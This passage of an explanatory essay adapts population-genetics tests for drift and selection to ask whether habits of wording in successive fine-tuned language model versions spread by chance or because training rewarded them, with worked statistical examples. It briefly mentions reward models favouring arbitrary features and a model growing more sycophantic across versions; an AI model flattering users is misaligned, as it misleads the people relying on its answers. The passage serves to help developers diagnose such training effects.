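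Developers can distinguish self-reinforcement from another reward by starting some runs with the trait common and others with it rare, as in the test for transmission bias. They still need rewritten answers to distinguish selection from hitchhiking, because removing a reward for playfulness would stop goblins from spreading in either case.

The same design works without a numerical reward. If editors or a filter chose the training examples, the comparison runs should use the same number of examples drawn at random. In preference optimisation, developers can pick at random which answer in each pair is labelled as chosen. In every case, each run must also generate its own data for later stages. If OpenAI had removed the Nerdy reward but reused supervised examples from a model trained with it, the new model could still have learned to mention goblins from those examples.

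Experiments on animals suggest adding a run with the suspect reward reversed, which should make the trait rarer. *Effect of Phenotype Selection on Genome Size Variation in Two Species* describes fruit flies bred for large bodies, for small bodies or without selection on size, with two separate lines of each kind. The reversed run corresponds to the flies bred for small bodies. It works best for common traits, since a trait at 2 per cent can fall by at most two percentage points.

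Angus varied the strength of selection in very small fly populations by changing the mating ratios of white-eyed and normal flies. Developers could similarly repeat the training with the suspect reward at half, normal and double weight. If the habit spread further with each increase in weight, an accidental difference between the groups would be a less likely explanation.

### How many runs are needed

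If the reward has no effect, three runs with it will still all end with more goblins than three runs without it one time in 20, by chance. With four runs in each group, this would happen one time in 70, and with five, one time in 252. These figures assume only that the runs are independent and that the developers chose the comparison in advance.

When the groups overlap, the number of runs depends on how large the effect is compared with the scatter. A common rule of thumb for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference is

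runs per group = 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference between groups)²

If runs typically differ by 1.1 percentage points and the reward adds one point, each group needs about 19 runs. If the reward adds three points, the formula gives about two, although four or five would be safer because two runs are too few to estimate the scatter well. A few pilot runs with the original reward can provide a first estimate of the scatter.

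Selection that is weak relative to drift may not produce consistent results across replicates. *Genome-Wide Effects of Long-Term Divergent Selection* describes a case where selection was strong enough to do so, in two lines of chickens bred in opposite directions for body weight. Their effective population size was about 35. Among the genetic regions already linked to the trait, the smallest effect corresponded to a selection coefficient of 0.19, so N × s was 6.6, and in simulations the favoured variant always replaced the alternative. For other genes with smaller effects, either variant could have replaced the other. Inconsistent replicates are therefore good evidence against strong selection, but they don't rule out a slight preference.

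Repeating all of a commercial model's fine-tuning dozens of times would be extremely expensive. Developers can save money by starting from a checkpoint saved just before the trait began to spread and repeating only the stage they suspect, though this cannot test anything that happened earlier. They can also use smaller models. Roe and colleagues could evaluate more than 1,000 models because they trained small LoRA add-ons on short data sets.

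A small model may respond to training differently from a large one. In Roe and colleagues' document runs, Qwen3-8B showed similar trends to Qwen3-32B for bliss and misalignment. Hopelessness also grew in models with 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, but the number of seed examples that led to growth sometimes differed. Small models are therefore more useful for testing whether a reward can spread a habit than for predicting how far the habit will spread in a commercial model.

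Reducing the amount of data causes a different problem, because drift is stronger in small samples. Replicates trained on 100 examples each could differ widely even if selection determined the outcome in the full-sized run. Developers who can't repeat the run at full size should shrink the model before they reduce the number of independent examples.

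## Testing a series of model versions, and what a failed test means

Sometimes nobody can repeat the training. Developers may have discarded the old data or the reward model, and researchers outside the company usually have only the versions it released. They can still measure the trait in each version, which gives a short series of frequencies. Population geneticists often work with similar records and have developed tests for selection that need only such a series.

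### The frequency increment test

The main obstacle is that the effective population size is usually unknown, so a large change in frequency could come from selection or from drift in a small population. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin solved this in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* (2013) with the frequency increment test, which compares the average change with the scatter of the changes.

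Raw changes are not comparable, because drift moves a common variant further than a rare one and has more effect over a longer gap. The test therefore rescales each change. If xᵢ is the frequency at time tᵢ, the rescaled change is

Yᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) / √(2xᵢ₋₁(1 − xᵢ₋₁)(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁))

Under drift, the Y values scatter around zero with a variance that depends only on the population size. An ordinary t-test can then show whether their average is too far from zero:

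t = average of Y / (S/√L)

Here L is the number of changes and S is the standard deviation of the Y values. The result has L − 1 degrees of freedom. Because S comes from the data, the investigator doesn't need to know the population size.

Suppose a habit appears in 2, 3, 4.5, 6 and 8 per cent of answers in five successive versions, with one round of training between versions.

| Step | Change | Y |
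|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 0.010 | 0.0505 |
| 3% to 4.5% | 0.015 | 0.0622 |
| 4.5% to 6% | 0.015 | 0.0512 |
| 6% to 8% | 0.020 | 0.0595 |

The average of Y is 0.0558 and S is 0.0059, so t is 0.0558/(0.0059/2), or about 19. With three degrees of freedom, drift would produce a t at least that far from zero about three times in 10,000.

For drift to cause changes this large, the effective population size would have to be about 160. In a population that small, the changes should also vary a lot, and some would probably be decreases. The actual changes are so similar that their scatter fits a population of about 14,000, in which drift would typically change the habit's frequency by only 0.2 percentage points per round. A developer who already knows the effective population size can skip the test and compare the rise directly with the drift formulas.

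The figure of three in 10,000 is less secure than it looks. The test assumes frequencies well away from 0 and 100 per cent, but 2 per cent of a population of 160 is only about three copies. The figure also depends heavily on how even the rises are, since four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. If the measured frequencies for the middle three versions had been 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5 per cent, with the same start and finish, t would be only 2.0, and drift would produce a larger t, in either direction, 14 per cent of the time. Sampling 300 answers per version commonly produces measurement errors large enough to turn the first series into the second.

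### What the test can detect

A significant result shows that the changes had a direction, but it doesn't show that training rewarded the habit. Feder and colleagues note that selection on a completely linked gene gives the same result, so a hitchhiking habit would also give a significant result. Transmission bias and self-reinforcement can also produce steady rises, as can answers getting gradually longer, if the measure is the share of answers that contain the habit.

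As with replicates, the rise that prompted the investigation can't count as evidence. If a model has 3,000 verbal habits and all of them drift, about one should produce a result so extreme that its probability under drift is only three in 10,000. Testing only versions released after someone noticed the habit is safer, although this may mean waiting for several more releases.

The test needs at least three versions, because two are enough to estimate a selection coefficient but not to measure scatter. Feder and colleagues avoided this limit by pooling replicates, each measured at two times. A company that has separately fine-tuned one parent model into several products could do the same, using the change from the parent to each product, provided the products didn't share training examples.

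The test can miss even strong selection. In simulations with a population of 10,000, it worked well when N × s was above about 10, but it lost power when selection was very strong, because a strongly favoured variant takes over between one measurement and the next, and later measurements add no information. The test also did poorly on viruses that had evolved at rising temperatures. Most of the mutations were probably beneficial, but only one series gave a significant result, partly because the researchers had sampled ten or fewer viruses each time. In yeast, the test detected selection on two of three likely beneficial mutations.

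### Verbs that may have drifted

Linguists have already used the test on habits of wording. *Evolutionary forces in language change* (Ahern, Newberry and colleagues, 2016) examined 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", using 704,081 examples from American texts written between 1810 and 2009. The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2017, with Newberry as first author.

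Linguists had generally expected irregular forms to give way to regular ones, which are easier to learn. The test rejected drift for only six verbs, and four of those were becoming irregular, with "dove" replacing "dived", "woke" replacing "waked", "lit" replacing "lighted" and "snuck" replacing "sneaked". Among the verbs that looked most consistent with drift, the more common ones had larger estimated population sizes. Reali and Griffiths's proof that chains of learners behave like a Wright–Fisher population gives reason to expect this, because usage should fluctuate less by chance when learners hear more examples.

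Ahern and colleagues also studied how "You asked not" became "You did not ask". They found selection for "did" in negative statements and commands but could not reject drift in questions, where the form first arose. They suggest that the form became common in questions by chance and that selection then spread it to other sentences. A model's habit could spread in the same way, becoming more common by drift in casual chat before a reward favours it elsewhere. But the only evidence that the form became common in questions by chance is that a test failed to reject drift, and for negative questions that test had just 513 examples.

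Linguists had often treated an S-shaped curve, in which a new form spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, as a sign of selection. Ahern and colleagues also showed that grouping the data into longer periods can make a random series look like this. A variant can also gain momentum. *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language* (2018) describes a simulation in which forms become more popular simply because their popularity has been rising.

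### Grouping the data differently

*Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) repeated the verb analysis with 13 ways of dividing the 200 years into periods. With most of these divisions, the test flagged three to seven verbs as selected, close to the original six, but not always the same ones. "Sneak" was significant in almost all the divisions that gave each period a similar number of examples, and in none that used periods of equal length. Only four verbs were significant in most divisions.

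Grouping can also create false positives. When Karjus and colleagues simulated 200 generations of pure drift, the test gave false positives for selection at the expected rate of about 5 per cent. The rate rose when they combined the generations into fewer periods, probably because averaging smooths out the noise. Investigators of a model lineage must similarly choose whether to count every checkpoint, every minor update or only the major releases. They should choose before they see the results, and then report whether other reasonable choices change the answer.

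Other problems arise when a record misses or obscures the early part of a change. Ahern and colleagues could not reject drift for "burned" replacing "burnt". But when Karjus and colleagues counted by decade, the share of "burned" rose from 36 to 62 and then 82 per cent in the first three decades. Most of the change happened in those decades, which the original analysis had grouped together. Similarly, an investigator who can measure only a company's recent releases may see a habit levelling off and miss its rapid rise in earlier ones.

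*Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023) later reached a different result for the same verb, "burn", with a p-value of 0.004, and found at least 18 verbs below 0.05. The original study also could not distinguish the change in "spill" from drift. For that verb, the later analysis estimates a population size of 624 if drift is the only force and 7,300 if the model includes selection. Assuming neutrality had made the population look small enough for chance to explain the change. The new results show how much a finding of drift can depend on the method, though they don't prove that selection acted on all 18 verbs.

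Word counts can mislead too. Many of the later examples of "spilt" in the corpus are adjectives rather than past-tense verbs, often in the phrase "cry over spilt milk". An investigator counting uses of "goblin" should likewise separate stray metaphors from answers to questions about fantasy games.

### Using arbitrary wording as a comparison

Geneticists have another test that doesn't need a series. John McDonald and Martin Kreitman introduced it in 1991, and it compares two classes of DNA change. Synonymous changes leave the protein the same, so they are close to neutral, while nonsynonymous changes alter it, and selection may act on them. For each class, the geneticist counts the variants that coexist within a species and the fixed differences between two species.

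If both classes are neutral, the ratio of fixed differences to coexisting variants should be the same in each, because a class that mutates twice as often will have twice as many of both. Strongly harmful mutations hardly affect the ratio, because selection removes them before they add much to either count. Favoured mutations raise it, because they spread quickly and so spend little time as coexisting variants, but add permanently to the fixed differences.

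A counterpart for language models could use arbitrary choices of wording, such as "begin" or "start", in place of synonymous changes. Suppose an investigator compares the first and latest versions of a model and finds these numbers:

| | Both forms still in use | Switched from one form to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary wording choices | 40 | 20 |
| Playful habits | 30 | 45 |

The arbitrary choices have one switch for every two mixed cases. At that ratio, the playful habits should have 15 switches, but they have 45, so 30 need another explanation. If the habits are independent, chance would produce a difference this large only about one time in 500.

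The comparison is weaker for models than for genes. In a species, the number of coexisting variants reflects a balance between new mutations and drift. A model may use both "begin" and "start" because it learned both in pretraining, and it may keep both even if it sees very little training data later. In that case, the theory gives no firm reason to expect equal ratios. The test also evaluates a whole class of habits at once. Kern and Hahn point out in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection* that it cannot detect selection from one or a few fixed differences, however strong the selection was.

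For a single habit, investigators can compare its rise with the changes in arbitrary choices of wording. Suppose the goblin metaphor and 400 other wordings each appeared in about 2 per cent of suitable answers in the first version. If only three of those wordings rose as much as the metaphor, a rise that large is unusual for this lineage. The wordings went through the same small data sets and checkpoint choices as the metaphor, so the comparison allows for drift that a formula based on the number of training examples would miss. But the comparison is evidence only if the investigators chose the habit for some reason other than its rise.

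The controls also have to be neutral, which is hard to guarantee. Reward models can score text higher for features as arbitrary as triple spaces, so they may also score "begin" above "start". Geneticists have the same problem. Harris, in *Neutral Evolution*, puts the share of the human genome that evolves neutrally at just 5 per cent. If training also favours many of the controls, they will change more than neutral wordings would, and a favoured habit will look less unusual.

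The opposite error is also possible. Suppose earlier training penalised whimsy and the developers later dropped the penalty. Playful habits could drift upwards while the arbitrary choices used as controls continued as before. The playful habits would then change more than the controls, even though no reward favoured them.

### Whether chance should be the default

All these tests assume neutrality and check whether the data contradict it. According to Quanta Magazine (2020), neutrality has been the default assumption in genetics since DNA sequencing confirmed that swapping one letter of a gene usually has little effect. The choice is partly practical. Matthew Hahn explains in Quanta Magazine's *Neutral Theory of Evolution Challenged by Evidence for DNA Selection* (2018) that a neutral model doesn't require the strength of selection or several other quantities that are hard to estimate.

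Being easy to calculate doesn't make a hypothesis probable, and biologists still disagree about how much of molecular evolution is neutral. By 1971, supporters of Kimura's theory regarded the steady rate of protein evolution as their strongest evidence, but John Gillespie, one of the theory's most persistent critics, and others found that the rate was much less steady than neutrality predicts. Gillespie also argued that hitchhiking, which he called "genetic draft", could change the frequency of neutral variants at random even in an enormous population. These changes would have no expected direction, but selection on neighbouring variants would cause them.

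Andrew Kern and Hahn renewed the criticism in 2018, for the theory's fiftieth anniversary. They reject Kimura's original argument from rates and cite McDonald–Kreitman tests in fruit flies, which suggest that selection fixed about half of all amino acid changes. They also point out that in plants and many other animals, as in fruit flies, there is less variation where there is less recombination, which hitchhiking predicts. They conclude that selection affects almost every part of every genome, and that the data have "overwhelmingly rejected" the neutral theory.

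Jensen, Payseur and colleagues (2019) reply in *The importance of the Neutral Theory in 1968 and 50 years on* that this conclusion depends on defining the theory too narrowly. Kimura never claimed that every change was neutral. The fruit fly estimates are uncertain and mostly concern DNA that codes for proteins, which is less than 2 per cent of the human genome. Much of the recombination pattern could come from selection removing harmful mutations along with their neighbours. Hitchhiking also does not change a neutral mutation's average chance of fixation, and it reduces the effective population size, which makes drift more important for slightly harmful mutations.

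Part of the dispute is about what counts as neutral. A variant that doesn't affect survival can still become more or less common because of nearby variants that do. Kern and Hahn count that as evidence against the theory, whereas Jensen and colleagues count it as a neutral variant in a smaller effective population. The practical difference matters more to a developer than the choice of words. If a verbal habit spread only because its checkpoint had the best coding score, the developer can't fix it by removing a reward for the habit, because the habit was never rewarded.

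The two sides also disagree about how many changes selection has favoured, and *Half a Century of Controversy* (Galtier, 2024) describes the debate as still active. Neither side's estimate applies to language models, where graders can see every verbal habit.

Both sides agree that a careless null model leads to mistakes. Kern and Hahn warn that researchers who assume neutrality for convenience can infer migrations that never happened. Jensen and colleagues warn that without a suitable null model, "inappropriate adaptive story-telling will be likely to proliferate". Their proposed baseline includes drift, changes in population size and the constant removal of harmful mutations. The baseline for a model lineage should similarly include whatever the investigator already knows to have happened, such as the addition of fresh human text, longer answers or a measured copying bias. Otherwise, the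 test may reject pure drift only because of a change the investigator already knew about.

Failing to reject a null hypothesis also doesn't establish that it is true. Ecologists have their own neutral theory, which treats all species in a community as equivalent, and Rosindell, Hubbell and colleagues (2012) explain in *The case for ecological neutral theory* that it cannot be both a null hypothesis and an approximation. An investigator who uses drift as a null hypothesis learns something when the data contradict it, and very little otherwise. Using drift as an approximation means accepting that it is slightly wrong and showing that the error is small. An investigator who writes "the test did not reject drift, so the habit drifted" has concluded that drift is a good approximation without showing that the error is small.

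The best default also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Developers who wrongly blame a reward for a harmless catchphrase may spoil a useful reward. But if they wrongly attribute growing sycophancy to chance, they will leave its cause in place, and the next version may be worse. For a harmful trait, it makes sense to investigate the reward even when drift could explain the rise.

### When the reward changes between versions

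Selection that keeps changing direction can also leave a record that looks neutral. *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from experiments that measured the effects of many mutations in yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. More than 1 per cent of the mutations were beneficial. In a constant environment, these would account for over 99 per cent of fixed changes, and genes would evolve far faster than they do.

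They argue that a mutation that helps in one environment often does harm in another, which biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy. A beneficial mutation starts to spread, but the environment changes and selection removes it before it reaches the whole population. Selection doesn't remove neutral mutations this way, so they make up most of the changes that last. Jianzhi Zhang, who led the research, says in SciTechDaily's *Evolution Is Not Neutral* (2025) that "the outcome was neutral, but the process was not neutral".

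To test this, the group evolved yeast for 800 generations, either in one growth medium throughout or in ten media for 80 generations each. Fewer beneficial mutations became established in the changing conditions. That supports one step of the argument, but a reviewer pointed out that the experiment didn't show that the remaining changes were neutral, and the group reworded its claim. Another reviewer, Olivier Tenaillon, noted that the timing is critical. Beneficial mutations have time to take over if the environment changes slowly, but they barely begin to spread if it changes very fast.

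In fine-tuning, a new reward model or new graders would be the change of environment. Suppose two rewards alternate, one multiplying the odds of a playful phrase by 1.5 and the other dividing them by 1.5. A phrase that starts at 10 per cent will go to 14.3, 10, 14.3 and 10 per cent. The frequency increment test gives a t of only 0.13 for this series, although selection caused every change. Karjus and colleagues found the same weakness in their artificial series. The test indicated drift when selection favoured first one form and then its rival, but it detected selection in either half alone.

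Whether a mutation spreads in the long run depends on its average effect over many generations. In Song and colleagues' model, a temporarily useful mutation is harmful on average, so it tends to disappear. If the average effect is close to zero, the mutation behaves more like a neutral one, and if it is positive, the mutation can still take over. The same should hold for a phrase that some rewards favour and others penalise.

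Investigators who have the training records can divide the series wherever the reward changed and analyse each part separately. They should take the dividing points from the records, because someone who chooses them by looking at the graph can find a trend in almost any random series. Each part may contain only two or three versions, too few for a useful frequency increment test. Scoring the same answers with each version's reward model would then be more informative, because it would show directly whether the preference had reversed.

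Selection can be inconsistent even under a constant reward. *Interaction-based evolution* argues that when a gene's effect depends on the other genes present, its frequency can rise and fall in a way that looks like drift. In the same way, a grader might like metaphors in short answers and dislike them in long ones. Metaphors would then become more or less common in each version depending on how long the answers were.

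### Why failing to reject drift is weak evidence

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. If a habit starts at a frequency of 10 per cent and has an advantage of 10 per cent per version, in an effective population of 1,000, the frequency increment test applied to five versions would detect the advantage only about 30 per cent of the time. Over many more versions, an advantage of that size would almost certainly make the habit universal.

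Suppose a developer thinks before the test that there is a 70 per cent chance that selection caused a rise and a 30 per cent chance that drift did. This might be because seven of the last ten unexplained habits turned out to have been rewarded. The test has 30 per cent power and a 5 per cent rate of false positives. If selection was the cause, the test fails to reject drift 70 per cent of the time, and if drift was the cause, 95 per cent of the time. After a failure to reject, the probability of selection is

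(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.63

The failed test lowered the probability of selection from 70 to 63 per cent, so selection is still the more likely explanation. The table shows how the result depends on the starting probability and the power of the test.

| Probability of selection before the test | Power | After failing to reject drift | After rejecting drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 63% | 93% |
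| 70% | 90% | 20% | 98% |
| 20% | 30% | 16% | 60% |
| 20% | 90% | 3% | 82% |

A failed test is informative only when its power is high. An investigator can estimate the power by simulating the lineage many times with a plausible selection coefficient and counting how often the test detects selection. For simplicity, the table treats selection and drift as the only possibilities. Hitchhiking, transmission bias and self-reinforcement would share the probability assigned to selection, because the test cannot distinguish them from selection.

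As with a reward audit, it helps to report the range of selection coefficients that fit the data. In the uneven series of 2, 3.5, 3.2, 6.5 and 8 per cent, the habit's odds grew by an average of 44 per cent per version, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 21 per cent to a rise of 160 per cent. That range includes zero, so the test doesn't reject drift, but it also includes advantages large enough to make the habit nearly universal within ten more versions. To call the habit effectively neutral, we would need an interval in which N × s stays well below 1 in both directions. With an effective size of 1,000, the whole interval would have to lie well within 0.1 per cent of zero, and five versions can't provide nearly that much precision.
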